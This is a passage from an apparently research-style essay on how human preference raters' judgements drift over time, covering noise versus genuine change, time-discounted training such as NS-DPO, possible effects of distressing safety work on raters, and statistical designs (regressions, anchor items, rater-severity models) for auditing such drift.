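An analyst needs a person's answers to the same item at different times to tell whether that person has changed. Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which search judges unknowingly saw near-identical copies of documents they had already judged. The judges gave the second copy a different label 15–24% of the time. In some collections, but not all, this rate rose with the time between seeing the two copies.

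A rater can give a different answer without having changed their opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone scored identical content inconsistently. They attributed 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot, and only one to a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied the problem with a task much closer to preference labelling. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and life expectancy gained. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and the sides and the order of the features were shuffled so that people wouldn't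 recognise the repeats.

Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, between 6% and 20% of answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's own usual answer, depending on the pair. Answers were less stable when the choice involved more trade-offs. (Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, so the results describe the more persistent participants.)

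Repeats within a session make it possible to separate noise from change. Suppose someone chooses patient A with probability $p$ in one session and $p'$ in another. The chance that two answers from different sessions disagree, minus the average chance that two answers from the same session disagree, is

$$\big[p(1-p') + p'(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + p'(1-p')\big] = (p-p')^2$$

If a rater is inconsistent but hasn't changed, their answers disagree as often within sessions as between them. If $p$, the chance that they pick a given answer, moves from 80% to 60%, their answers disagree 40% of the time within sessions and 44% of the time between them. This difference is the square of the shift in $p$, so small changes are very hard to detect. The 15-point shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use as an illustration would add only 2.25 points of disagreement.

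This comparison shows that something changed between sessions, but a bad day would have the same effect as a change of mind. A third session helps distinguish the two, because a rater who was tired in the second session should return to their original answers, while one who has changed their mind should keep the new ones.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how well the models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). If people's moods just varied at random from session to session, models from sessions a week apart would agree as well as models from sessions a day apart. The decline is therefore weak evidence of gradual change.

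They then divided people by how stable their answers and fitted models were. Of the two largest groups, one was stable on both measures (147 people) and the other was unstable on both (153). People in the unstable group seemed to keep changing how much weight they gave to each feature. Some of this apparent change is an artefact. The measure of change adds up the differences from one session to the next, so it can only rise. And with eight weights estimated from 60 choices, anyone who answers erratically will appear to have shifting weights, even if their values never change.

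Prediction errors are better evidence. For the unstable group, a model trained on one session usually made more mistakes the further ahead it predicted. Constant noise would produce the same error rate however far ahead the model predicted, so either these people's preferences were changing or their answers were becoming noisier.

The people with stable answers also changed over the sessions, relying on fewer features and giving more weight to the most important one. This change is harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues suggest that mental fatigue may have led people to take shortcuts, or that practice may have helped them work out what they cared about.

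### Giving old labels less weight

If people have really changed their minds, old labels are out of date, and a developer may want to discount them. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a method for this called non-stationary direct preference optimisation, or NS-DPO, first released in 2024. It starts from a Bradley-Terry model whose scores can change over time, and it gives each label a weight that shrinks with age. Written for a reward model, the quantity to minimise is

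$$-\sum_i \omega^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $t_i$ is the time step at which a rater gave label $i$, $T$ is the present, and $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1. When $\omega$ is 0.95, the value in several of the experiments, a label loses half its weight in about 14 steps. As $\omega$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary training. NS-DPO applies the same weights when training the language model directly.

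NS-DPO worked well on simulated drift. In one test, Son and colleagues gradually shifted survey answers from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 time steps. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. In another test, where the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's, its advantage reached about 20 points when the switch came late and flipped most preferences. Without drift, NS-DPO did as well as the standard method.

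All these tests define success as matching the most recent preferences. That is the right target if raters have learned something or public opinion has moved, but not if the raters were exhausted when they gave those labels.

The table shows how much this affects a pooled preference. It assumes 100 time steps with equal numbers of labels, a discount of 0.95 per step and a shift of 15 percentage points while it lasts. The error is the distance between the weighted average of the labels and the preference the developer wants to capture.

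| What happened to the raters | Preference wanted | Error with equal weights | Error with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their minds at step 91 | The new one | 13.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Were strained in steps 91–100 | The normal one | 1.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Were strained in steps 1–10 | The normal one | 1.5 points | Under 0.1 points |

Discounting gives the last ten steps 40% of the total weight instead of 10%. This reduces the error by about a third if the raters have changed their minds, but quadruples it if they are temporarily labeling badly. The labels in the first two rows are the same, so the developer can't tell from them which weights to use. Discounting would remove almost all the effect of an early period of bad labeling, but only because the bad labels happened to come early.

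Keswani and colleagues say that reweighting could suit genuine changes of preference, while methods designed for noisy labels would suit random inconsistency. Temporary strain that pushes many raters the same way fits neither category, because the developer doesn't want to follow it and it doesn't cancel out like noise. A developer who knows the affected dates can give labels from those dates less weight, wherever they fall in the project, or collect them again, as Bing did after the festival.

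Even with good records, it can be hard to decide whether early or later sessions better reflect people's values. In the kidney study, some participants came to rely on fewer features. Their early sessions are the better guide if they were tired, but their later sessions are better if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which is true from choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

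## Why would drift depend on the topic of the prompt?

Raters have good reason to judge responses differently on different topics. Someone whose mother died last week probably wants sympathy before advice, unlike someone asking how to sort a spreadsheet. A sensible rater, rested or exhausted, will choose validating responses more often on distressing prompts. Variation by topic is therefore evidence of bias from the rater's state only if it changes with that state.

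### How the mix of prompts can create or hide drift

Suppose validating responses win 50% of comparisons on neutral prompts and 70% on prompts about distress. If distress prompts make up a tenth of the data, validating responses win 52% overall. The table shows the effect of raising that share to 30%.

| | Share of distress prompts | Wins on distress prompts | Wins on neutral prompts | Wins overall |
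|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 70% | 50% | 52% |
| More distress prompts, same raters | 30% | 70% | 50% | 56% |
| More distress prompts, changed raters | 30% | 57% | 50% | 52% |

In the second row, the total rises by 4 points although nobody's judgement has changed. In the third, raters' judgements have shifted by 13 points on distress prompts, but the total stays the same. An analyst who plotted only the total would wrongly conclude that raters had changed in the second row and would miss the large shift in the third.

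Plotting each topic separately solves this if the topics are narrow enough. If the "distress" prompts change from bad days at work to suicidal thoughts, the 70% could move for the same reason the total did.

In the choice model from earlier, a rater's taste for warmth can be split into two parts:

$$\gamma_t = g_k + h_k\, s_t$$

Here $k$ is the topic of the current prompt and $s_t$ is how strained the rater is. The rater's stable taste for warmth on that topic is $g_k$, and $h_k$ is how much strain changes it. Differences in $g_k$ between topics are ordinary preferences. If $h_k$ is larger for distress prompts, strain from any source, including a bad night's sleep, will affect choices most on those prompts. Sensitive prompts may also raise $s_t$ themselves. That strain could then carry over and affect choices on later neutral prompts, provided $h_k$ isn't zero for them.

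### Two routes to a strained rater

The two routes that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, direct exposure and carryover from safety labelling, should leave different signs in the labels.

| Explanation | When choices shift | What the shift follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preference for warmth on distress prompts | Never | Only the topic of the current prompt |
| Exposure during preference work | Within a session, with some recovery after a break | The share of sensitive prompts among recent items |
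| Carryover from safety labelling | From the first comparison of a session | The rater's earlier assignments and the time since them |

A rater might classify descriptions of abuse from Monday to Wednesday and compare responses on Thursday. Carryover from the earlier work would affect all of Thursday's session, so comparing early labels with late ones could miss it. Giving each session its own baseline helps when raters leave early on bad days, but it would remove this effect from the analysis completely. The useful comparison is between the rater's sessions after safety work and those after something harmless, such as checking code.

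If the change never fades, it is closer to a trait than a state. *Locating Risk*, a study of how task designers warn workers about disturbing content, lists shifts in belief among the documented effects of such work, along with burnout and post-traumatic stress. (*Locating Risk* (2025) also notes that as software takes over routine labelling, people get more of the sensitive material.)

### What raters read

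The best public evidence for direct exposure is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which reported from leaked documents that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several replies. OpenAI tries to filter out personal information first, but some gets through. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, and some ask it to keep what they tell it private.

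This is much closer to preference labelling than content moderation is. But intimate conversations aren't necessarily distressing, and the hypothesis depends on how often raters meet distressing ones and whether their ratings change afterwards. A rater's state could also affect how they apply the instructions. One guide describes the style of an excellent response as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and a rater's mood could affect how much warmth seems appropriate. But the same project trains ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, which should discourage raters from favouring excessive validation.

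Varsha Bansal's Guardian investigation of the people who rate Google's AI, reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes other raters who saw extreme content mixed with routine work. It also reports that time limits fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. If a rater starts seeing extreme content and gets less time per task in the same months, a shift in the labels could come from haste as easily as from distress.

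Some work exposes people to distressing topics but produces no preference labels. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* describes a project in which hundreds of contractors sent prompts to other companies' chatbots and logged the replies. One spreadsheet held 3,748 prompts, hundreds of them about suicide and self-harm. This kind of work is relevant to the hypothesis only if the same people later compare responses.

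There is some evidence that employers move data workers between very different jobs. TheWrap describes a Kenyan worker named Mathenge, whose employer, Sama, first had him label images for self-driving cars and then moved him to disturbing text for OpenAI. The OpenAI job was part of the work that *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) made public. Mathenge's disturbing work came second, but for carryover it would have to come first, followed by preference work.

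*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, surveyed 160 American data workers, and 87% said they were regularly given tasks they lacked adequate training for. That fits with frequent reassignment, but it doesn't show which tasks people moved between. Only 23% had employer health insurance, so many who were struggling may have had little access to treatment.

Workers report that labelling toxic text affects them. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) surveyed people doing this work about how it affected their well-being compared with similar work on harmless text. They were asked after their first 100 labels and then about every 2 hours and 45 minutes. Of the respondents, 30.2% said it affected them "much more" and 32.1% said "a bit more". These figures use each person's most negative answer, so people who answered more often had more chances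 to give a negative one.

*I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of content moderators' mental health, included a control group of technology support and data labelling workers. Customer support is itself stressful, so this comparison may understate the harm from the content. The study warns that people who deliberately provoke AI models into harmful output could face similar risks if their employers don't plan for them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) adds that these testers, unlike moderators, have to role-play and help create the disturbing text.

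Workers may also have little chance to prepare. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that online crowd workers often get graphic tasks with little or no warning. Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, reported that contractors sued Scale AI and two other companies in January 2025, alleging that the companies had failed to disclose how disturbing the material was. The allegations are unproven, and even if a court accepted them, they would concern harm to the workers and wouldn't show whether the labels changed.

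### Would strain make raters favour validation?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to increasingly favour responses that go beyond ordinary warmth as exposure builds up. These responses acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and stay with it for a long time before suggesting anything practical. The paper calls this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity".

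Suppose a user writes that a friend has cut them off and they can't stop crying. One response spends three paragraphs telling the user that this sounds devastating and that all their hurt makes sense. The other expresses sympathy, asks what happened, and suggests talking to someone the user trusts. A rested rater might have no preference between the two. On this hypothesis, the same rater would lean towards the first after a week of such prompts.

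The argument draws on two ideas from psychology. People often treat their own mood as information about the thing they are judging, so a distressed rater may find a soothing response better. Attachment theory, which concerns how people seek comfort from others, suggests that distress makes them want closeness and safety. Both ideas are plausible, but they explain what a distressed person would want to receive, whereas a rater is choosing for somebody else and may be following a written guide.

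Research on desensitisation gives a reason to expect the opposite. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two national surveys in Poland and an experiment with 76 people. In one survey, 1,007 adults rated six hateful statements on a seven-point scale of offensiveness. People who often encountered hate speech found the statements less upsetting, according to The Journalist's Resource. That could also be because people who don't mind hate speech spend more time where it is common.

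The experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled what people read, though it was small. According to ISRA's *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary from a research society, exposure reduced people's sensitivity to offensive language and increased their prejudice. In the survey, frequent exposure went with *less* prejudice after the researchers accounted for desensitisation, and they couldn't explain why.

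A later brain-imaging experiment, described by PsyPost (2023), concluded that reading hate speech weakens the brain's response to other people's pain. Its sample was also small and mostly young. If distressing prompts have a similar effect, raters would come to see users' troubles as less serious and might prefer brisker, more practical responses.

Past exposure to toxic content can make people more or less likely to rate a comment toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people who had witnessed toxic content online had 0.78 times the odds of rating a new comment toxic, while people who had been its targets had 1.48 times the odds. Starting from a 50% chance, those ratios give 44% and 60%. The researchers suggest that witnesses compare new comments with worse ones they have seen, while targets sympathise with potential victims. These results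 compare different people and don't track changes in the same person. Participants also answered the questions about their past after the labelling, which may have affected their answers. Still, a rater who has lived through abuse may change differently while reading about it than one who has not.

None of these studies asked anyone to choose between two responses, and hateful comments differ from a user's grief. Still, the studies show that an audit should look for a shift in either direction, because a one-sided test for growing validation would not detect desensitisation among raters.

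There is even less direct evidence on mood. *Who and What?* (2026), which studied why people disagree when they label offensive language, notes that annotator mood may be impractical to measure reliably. Repeated well-being questions like those in the 2021 toxicity study would be a crude but easy measure. An analyst could then check whether a rater's labels differ around the times they report feeling worse.

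### Standards that move with the mix

A rater's standards can also shift with how common something is, without any distress. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. In one of the two conditions, blue dots became rarer after the first 200, and people started calling purple dots blue. People who saw a steady mix judged the dots almost identically at the beginning and the end, which is modest evidence against any effect of time on task alone in such a simple judgement.

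The effect appeared even when people were warned about it or paid to stay consistent. It also extended to moral judgements. When people reviewed 240 research proposals and unethical ones became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The effect reversed in a version of the dot experiment where blue dots became more common, and people called fewer dots blue.

A preference project that adds many crisis prompts could have a similar effect. After a run of messages about suicide, a message about loneliness may no longer seem to call for much comfort, so the rater picks the practical response. This shift in standard would look like desensitisation in the data. Time off might help to distinguish the two, since desensitisation should fade when the rater is away from work, while a shifted standard might last until the mix of prompts changes. Short pauses probably wouldn't be enough, because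 the people judging dots could take a break every 50 trials and their standards still moved.

Feedback can reverse the direction of drift. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells, explains that when targets are rare, people usually become less inclined to report one if they learn after each trial whether they were right. Without that feedback, they can become more inclined to report one, as Levari and colleagues found. A project that corrects raters item by item might therefore see a different drift from one that doesn't, even with the same prompts.

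These habits can carry over from one task to the next. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions in two blocks, each with one of four combinations of disease prevalence and feedback. People whose first block had few diseased lesions and included feedback were more cautious about reporting disease in the second. The study found no sign that expertise protected against this effect, although its measure of expertise was crude.

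This is a close experimental parallel to carryover, and it involves no trauma. A former safety labeller who treats ambiguous prompts differently may be distressed, or may still be applying the standards of their last job. Comparing people who came from disturbing safety work with those who came from equally strict but harmless checking work would help separate these explanations.

### Inconsistency by theme in PRISM and PluriHarms

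Among analyses of feedback datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues' comes closest to this question because it examined inconsistency by theme. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, the two scores that the same person gave to similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 pairs (36%), compared with 20% in PRISM.

The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of inconsistency. It came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meant to be worse than the other. A rater who correctly scored the worse prompt 20 points higher would count as inconsistent. In the three pairs where both prompts made the same request in different words, 29% of the differences exceeded 15 points.

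Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. They modelled this ratio for 97 people. After accounting for traits, the variance between themes was 0.036, compared with 0.008 between people and 0.026 left unexplained. The traits, including past experience of toxicity, predicted very little, although the ratio measures how consistent people's ratings were, not how severe.

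Much of the variance between themes could come from the prompts rather than from a state that sensitive topics trigger in raters, because the ratio compares ratings of different prompts within a theme. If one theme contains both mild and extreme requests, even perfectly consistent raters will give it a wide spread of scores.

The individual pairs don't suggest that distressing material makes people's ratings more erratic. The table shows how often people rated the milder prompt as more harmful than the worse one by more than 15 points.

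| Topic of the pair | Ratings | Clearly in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 98 | 11.2% |
| Animal abuse | 100 | 10.0% |
| Student records | 95 | 7.4% |
| Child grooming | 99 | 3.0% |

One of the most disturbing topics has the lowest rate, and with about 100 ratings per pair, most of these gaps could be chance. The rate also depends on where the scores fall on the scale. Only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart to a pair of equivalent prompts about Goldman Sachs, compared with 24% for a pair about sabotaging a nuclear reactor. But the Goldman Sachs prompts averaged 6 out of 100, so most people's scores had little room to differ.

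In PRISM, the researchers classed all the inconsistent scores for generic content, such as greetings, as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference. They classed most of those for value-laden content as preferences that people construct on the spot. This split by topic is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the content to decide between the two categories. None of these analyses followed raters through a session, so they can't show whether reading one prompt changed the judgement of another.

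### Recent exposure

An audit can look for such an effect by measuring *recent exposure*, the share of sensitive prompts among the items a rater has just judged. If $d_j$ is 1 when item $j$ is sensitive and 0 otherwise, recent exposure over the last $n$ items is

$$e_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{t-j}$$

The current item isn't included, so its own topic can't raise the score. Recent exposure is also easier to separate from time on task than total exposure, because a rater's total can only grow during a session, while recent exposure can rise and fall.

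A window of only the last one or two items would mostly pick up contrast between neighbouring prompts. A window of several dozen is better suited to detecting strain, but the share of sensitive prompts varies less from one window to the next. If 10% of prompts are sensitive and arrive in random order, a window of 30 items contains three on average, and 97% of windows contain six or fewer, so an analyst would rarely see what happens after heavy exposure. Projects that group prompts by topic would provide more variation, but their batches may also differ in other ways. Analysts should choose the window length before looking at the labels, because trying many lengths makes a chance pattern easy to find.

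Neutral prompts are best for isolating an effect of recent exposure. If raters choose the warmer of two cooking answers more often after ten sensitive prompts than after one, the difference can't come from the cooking question. Distress prompts are harder to compare when they arrive in clusters, because a clustered prompt may be more serious than an isolated one. Randomizing the order removes this problem for both kinds of prompt.

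But a clean test can still miss a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect little or no shift on most neutral prompts. Suppose strain adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing a validating response on distress prompts and 0.1 on neutral ones. The rates in the example at the start would rise from 70% to 78% on distress prompts, but only from 50% to 52.5% on neutral ones. A flat result on neutral prompts would therefore be evidence against broad carryover, but only weak evidence against a shift confined to distress prompts. Presenting distress prompts in random order, with similar pairs of responses after light and heavy exposure, would test for that shift more directly.

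Raters' control over their work can also distort measures of their exposure to upsetting material. Cox reports that the OpenAI contractors pick tasks from a dashboard. If raters can tell which tasks will be upsetting, those who feel drained may avoid them, and the most strained people would then have the lowest recent exposure. The contractors must also escalate tasks that raise safety concerns. A rater may read a terrible conversation and pass it on without leaving a preference label, so the exposure record has to include every prompt the rater opened, because completed labels alone would miss some of the worst material.

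## How can rater state be separated from changes in models, prompts, rules and staff?

Suppose a project's raters choose the warmer of two responses 50% of the time in January and 60% in June. In between, the developer switches to a newer model, adds prompts about distress, rewrites the rating guide and replaces a third of the raters. Any of these changes could explain the rise. For example, if the new raters have always chosen warm responses 80% of the time and the remaining raters still choose them 50% of the time, the average is 60%.

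A regression can account for recorded changes, as long as they didn't all happen together. If they did, the project has to change how it assigns work.

### Building the regression

The simplest version relates each choice to one feature of the responses:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \gamma\,\Delta z$$

If $\Delta z$ is 1 when the left response is warmer and −1 when the right one is, then $\gamma$ is the log-odds of choosing the warmer response. In the example, $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 0.41.

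Warm responses might win because they are longer or better, so the next step is to add differences in length and quality to the regression. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* uses a similar regression to test whether raters reward the phrase "rather than", which is now very common in AI-written text. It relates raters' choices in several preference datasets to whether each response contains the phrase and to the difference in length. Raters favoured the phrase. The regression leaves out ties, but a study of fatigue should include them because tired raters may declare more of them.

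The remaining terms describe the circumstances of each choice:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \beta_r + \alpha\,\Delta u + \big(\gamma_r + g_k + M_v + R_w + a\,\tau + b\,d + \eta\,e\big)\,\Delta z$$

As in the choice model above, $\Delta u$ is the difference in quality and $\beta_r$ is the rater's lean towards one side of the screen. The terms in the large brackets make up the taste for warmth. They have to multiply $\Delta z$ because a date term outside the brackets could only pick up a growing lean to the left or right. Adding more controls outside the brackets would not account for any change in taste.

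| Term in the brackets | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Rater, $\gamma_r$ | Lasting differences in taste between old and new staff |
| Topic, $g_k$ | A growing share of prompts on which most people want warmth |
| Model version, $M_v$ | Changes in what comes with warmth, such as clearer advice from a newer model |
| Rule version, $R_w$ | New instructions about tone |
| Time on task, $a\tau$ | Drift within sessions, which longer shifts could turn into drift over months |
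| Date, $bd$ | Gradual change shared by all raters |
| Recent exposure, $\eta e$ | The effect of recent sensitive prompts, which could otherwise look like an effect of long hours |

The estimates of interest are $a$, $b$ and $\eta$. The date coefficient $b$ is the weakest evidence of rater state because it also picks up every unrecorded gradual change. An analyst can look for lost attention, rather than changed taste, by letting $\alpha$ vary with the same circumstances. The quality term also accounts for pairs becoming closer in quality, as they probably did for Llama 2, but only if the quality scores don't come from the labels.

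### When a control removes the effect itself

Controlling for a rule change can also remove the effect of any fatigue the change causes. Suppose a new guide doubles raters' work by asking them to write a critique of every pair. From that day, exhausted raters favour short responses by an extra 0.4 in log-odds, although the guide doesn't mention length. In a regression for length, the rule term would absorb the whole 0.4, and the analyst would conclude that the raters were following instructions. The Guardian's account of Google's raters suggests that this could happen, since their time limits and their material both changed within months.

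Frequent model updates cause a similar problem. If raters' taste drifts by 0.02 a week for 20 weeks, the total is 0.4. But if the developer also releases a new version every week and the regression has a separate term for each version, the drift can be estimated only from the movement within each week, which is about 0.02.

Data cleaning can have the same effect before the regression is run. In their study of drifting image labellers, Mou and colleagues kept people who had failed attention checks, because failing a check is a form of drift. A company may be right to delete such sessions from its training data, but it needs to keep them for an audit.

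### Date, start date and tenure

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that preferences shift as exposure builds up, so it would be natural to add a rater's tenure, the time since they joined. But tenure is just today's date minus the start date, so any two of the three fix the third. Suppose an analyst finds these values for the taste for warmth:

| | In January | In February | In March |
|---|---|---|---|
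| Joined in January | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Joined in February | | 0 | 0.05 |
| Joined in March | | | 0 |

One explanation is that each month on the job adds 0.05. Another is that everybody's taste rises by 0.05 per calendar month, perhaps because of the news or the season, while each month's recruits start out 0.05 lower than the last. Both fit every number in the table. In general, for any constant $c$,

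$$b_1\,\text{date} + b_2\,\text{start} + b_3\,\text{tenure} = (b_1 + c)\,\text{date} + (b_2 - c)\,\text{start} + (b_3 - c)\,\text{tenure}$$

because date − start − tenure is zero. More data doesn't help. The regression above already has a baseline for each rater, which includes the start date, so adding tenure to it would leave date and tenure inseparable.

Demographers know this as the age-period-cohort problem. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* attributes age effects to growing older, period effects to the passage of calendar time, and cohort effects to being born in a particular generation. For raters, age corresponds to tenure, period to date, and cohort to start date.

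Analysts often get an answer by leaving out one of the three effects. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends*, a paper on measuring trends in autism, points out that this assumes the omitted effect is zero. It cites a critic who showed that one study's method could just as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

The problem affects only straight-line trends. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* explains that the non-linear parts of a trend can be separated easily. For example, if everyone's taste jumps on 3 March, whatever their tenure, the cause is linked to the date. If each group of recruits changes quickly in its first week and then settles, the cause is linked to tenure.

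A project can also assign start dates at random among people it has already hired. If some start in January and others in February, the two groups should be alike on average, and comparing them on the same day isolates the effect of an extra month's work. This fails if the people who find the work hardest leave, because the January group will have lost more of them.

The same arithmetic applies within a day, since the time of day is the start of the shift plus the hours worked. The study of Swedish nurses partly separated time of day from hours worked by comparing people from two shifts while the shifts overlapped.

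### Anchor items and overlapping batches

When each rater judges each pair only once, an analyst can't separate a passing state from that person's own reading of the pair. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling error into parts due to the item, the person's stable habits, and the situation, such as fatigue, hunger or a noisy room. Separating these parts requires several people to each label the same items more than once.

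They applied the idea to a dataset in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and, two months later, reviewed the labels without knowing whose they were. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation of errors was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between people and 0.22 between trials. The between-trial figure probably doesn't measure rater state alone, because the second round asked people to judge whether existing labels and explanations made sense, which is a different task from labelling.

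Anchor items hold the task and the responses fixed, so they can reveal drift that ordinary scores miss. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of clinical exams for medical students, examiners' ordinary scores had no significant trend over the exam. But the exams also included filmed performances, and examiners scored the same films 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they saw them late than when they saw them early.

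Anchors rule out newer models and harder prompts as causes, but not new rules, which can change how people judge an old pair. They can also fail in several ways:

- Raters may remember them. If their true preference for the warmer response rises from 50% to 60%, but they recognise half the pairs and repeat their old answers, the measured rate is only 55%.
- The pairs may be too easy. A shift of 0.4 in log-odds moves an evenly matched pair from 50% to 60%, but a pair that raters already judge the same way 95% of the time only moves to 96.6%.
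- The right answer may change. A question about who is president of South Africa makes a poor anchor if there is an election halfway through the project.

Showing an anchor early to a random half of the raters and late to the other half avoids the memory problem, but it requires more raters because individual tastes no longer cancel out. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* instead took 40 passages from early in each batch and showed them again later under new identifiers. The repeat always came later, so raters' memory of the first showing could have hidden some drift.

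Repeats also need a baseline of ordinary inconsistency, which the kidney study could get from its repeats within each session. Dropping the worst raters won't remove that inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical rater is routinely inconsistent.

Overlapping batches extend the same idea to a whole project. When a new model is introduced, the old one still generates some of the responses for a few weeks, and some raters work on both batches. The date then no longer determines which model produced a response. Exam boards link tests similarly, through shared raters or shared tasks. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* includes simulations in which some of these shared raters and tasks change between tests, because both change in practice.

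It is safest to have the same people judge the same pairs in both batches. If only the raters overlap and they have all come to prefer warmer responses, the new responses will seem more appealing than the old ones. If only the pairs overlap and the new staff have different tastes, the staff change will look like drift.

Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, show what goes wrong without such overlap. They analysed 38,910 Slovenian school-leaving essays from five years, each marked by at least two raters. Their model must assume that rater biases sum to zero. Otherwise, raising every essay's estimated quality by two points and lowering every rater's estimated bias by two points would fit the scores equally well. They consider the assumption natural because it seems odd to call the consensus of all raters biased.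 But changes in rater state can shift that consensus. If all the raters had become two points more generous in 2014, the model would have overestimated the quality of the 2014 essays. Mixing some 2010 essays into the 2014 pile would have exposed the change.

### Tracking drift in individual raters

In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) tested whether a statistical model could recover drift he had deliberately created. Ten ordinary raters each marked the same 134 student essays on a five-point scale over four days, about a quarter each day. Five more raters marked the essays, three with instructions to change their strictness from day to day and two with instructions to use the scale in an unusual way.

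In the model, the score depends on the essay's quality minus the rater's severity that day. Severity on one day is probably close to severity the day before:

$$S_{r,t} \sim N(S_{r,t-1},\ \sigma_r)$$

$S_{r,t}$ is the severity of rater $r$ on day $t$, and $\sigma_r$ measures how much that rater's severity tends to change from one day to the next. Linking the days makes the estimates more stable when there are few scores per day. The table shows the three raters who had to drift and two ordinary raters. Higher numbers mean stricter marking, and one unit is a standard deviation of essay quality.

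| Rater | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | $\sigma_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Become stricter each day | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 12 | Become more lenient each day | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| 13 | Alternate between strict and lenient | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 4 | None | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 5 | None | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.28 | 0.11 |

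The model recovered the planted drift, at least in direction, for all three raters. Its estimates were also stable over time for the two raters with unusual scoring habits. But Rater 4, whom nobody had told to drift, has a higher $\sigma_r$ than Rater 12. Rater 4 may really have changed from day to day, but the model can't be used to tell why, because it would give the same estimates for a rater who was tired, one who was following instructions to drift and one who had rethought the marking scheme.

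The planted changes were also large, up to 1.5 standard deviations, and every rater marked every essay, whereas real projects have far fewer judgements per item. In Uto's simulations, the typical error in daily severity was 0.17 when everyone marked everything and 0.28 when only two raters marked each essay. Without the link between days, the errors were 0.24 and 0.40. The simulated scores came from the model being tested, which biases the results in its favour. The results also depended on the analyst's prior assumption about drift. When data were sparse, a strong assumption of stability understated real changes, and a weak one made steady raters look erratic.

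Each rater marked the essays in a separate random order, so an essay that one person marked on the first day might reach another on the fourth. If all the raters had become stricter over time, essays would have received lower scores from the raters who marked them later. The design can therefore reveal shared drift that Zupanc and Štrumbelj's model would miss. It works only when all the items exist before rating begins, because a response written in June can't be rated the previous January.

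For preference labels, an analyst could replace severity with each rater's preference for warm responses and let it vary from day to day in the same way. This would take more labels, because a single choice contains less information than a score out of five.

### Randomising breaks, rules and exposure

The random breaks described earlier can show that rest changes the labels, but not whether the rater needed rest from long hours, boredom or upsetting material. They can also miss a real effect if 15 minutes isn't long enough to recover. Some raters will take extra breaks, particularly if they feel tired, so the comparison should use the breaks the project assigned, not the ones raters took.

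Introducing a new guide in stages solves much of the problem with rule changes. For example, a random half of the raters could switch in March and the other half in April. During March, both groups work on the same dates with the same models and prompts, so a difference between them comes from the guide or from the extra work it causes. A third group could receive the new wording without the extra work to separate these two effects. The comparison would be less clear if raters in different groups talked to each other.

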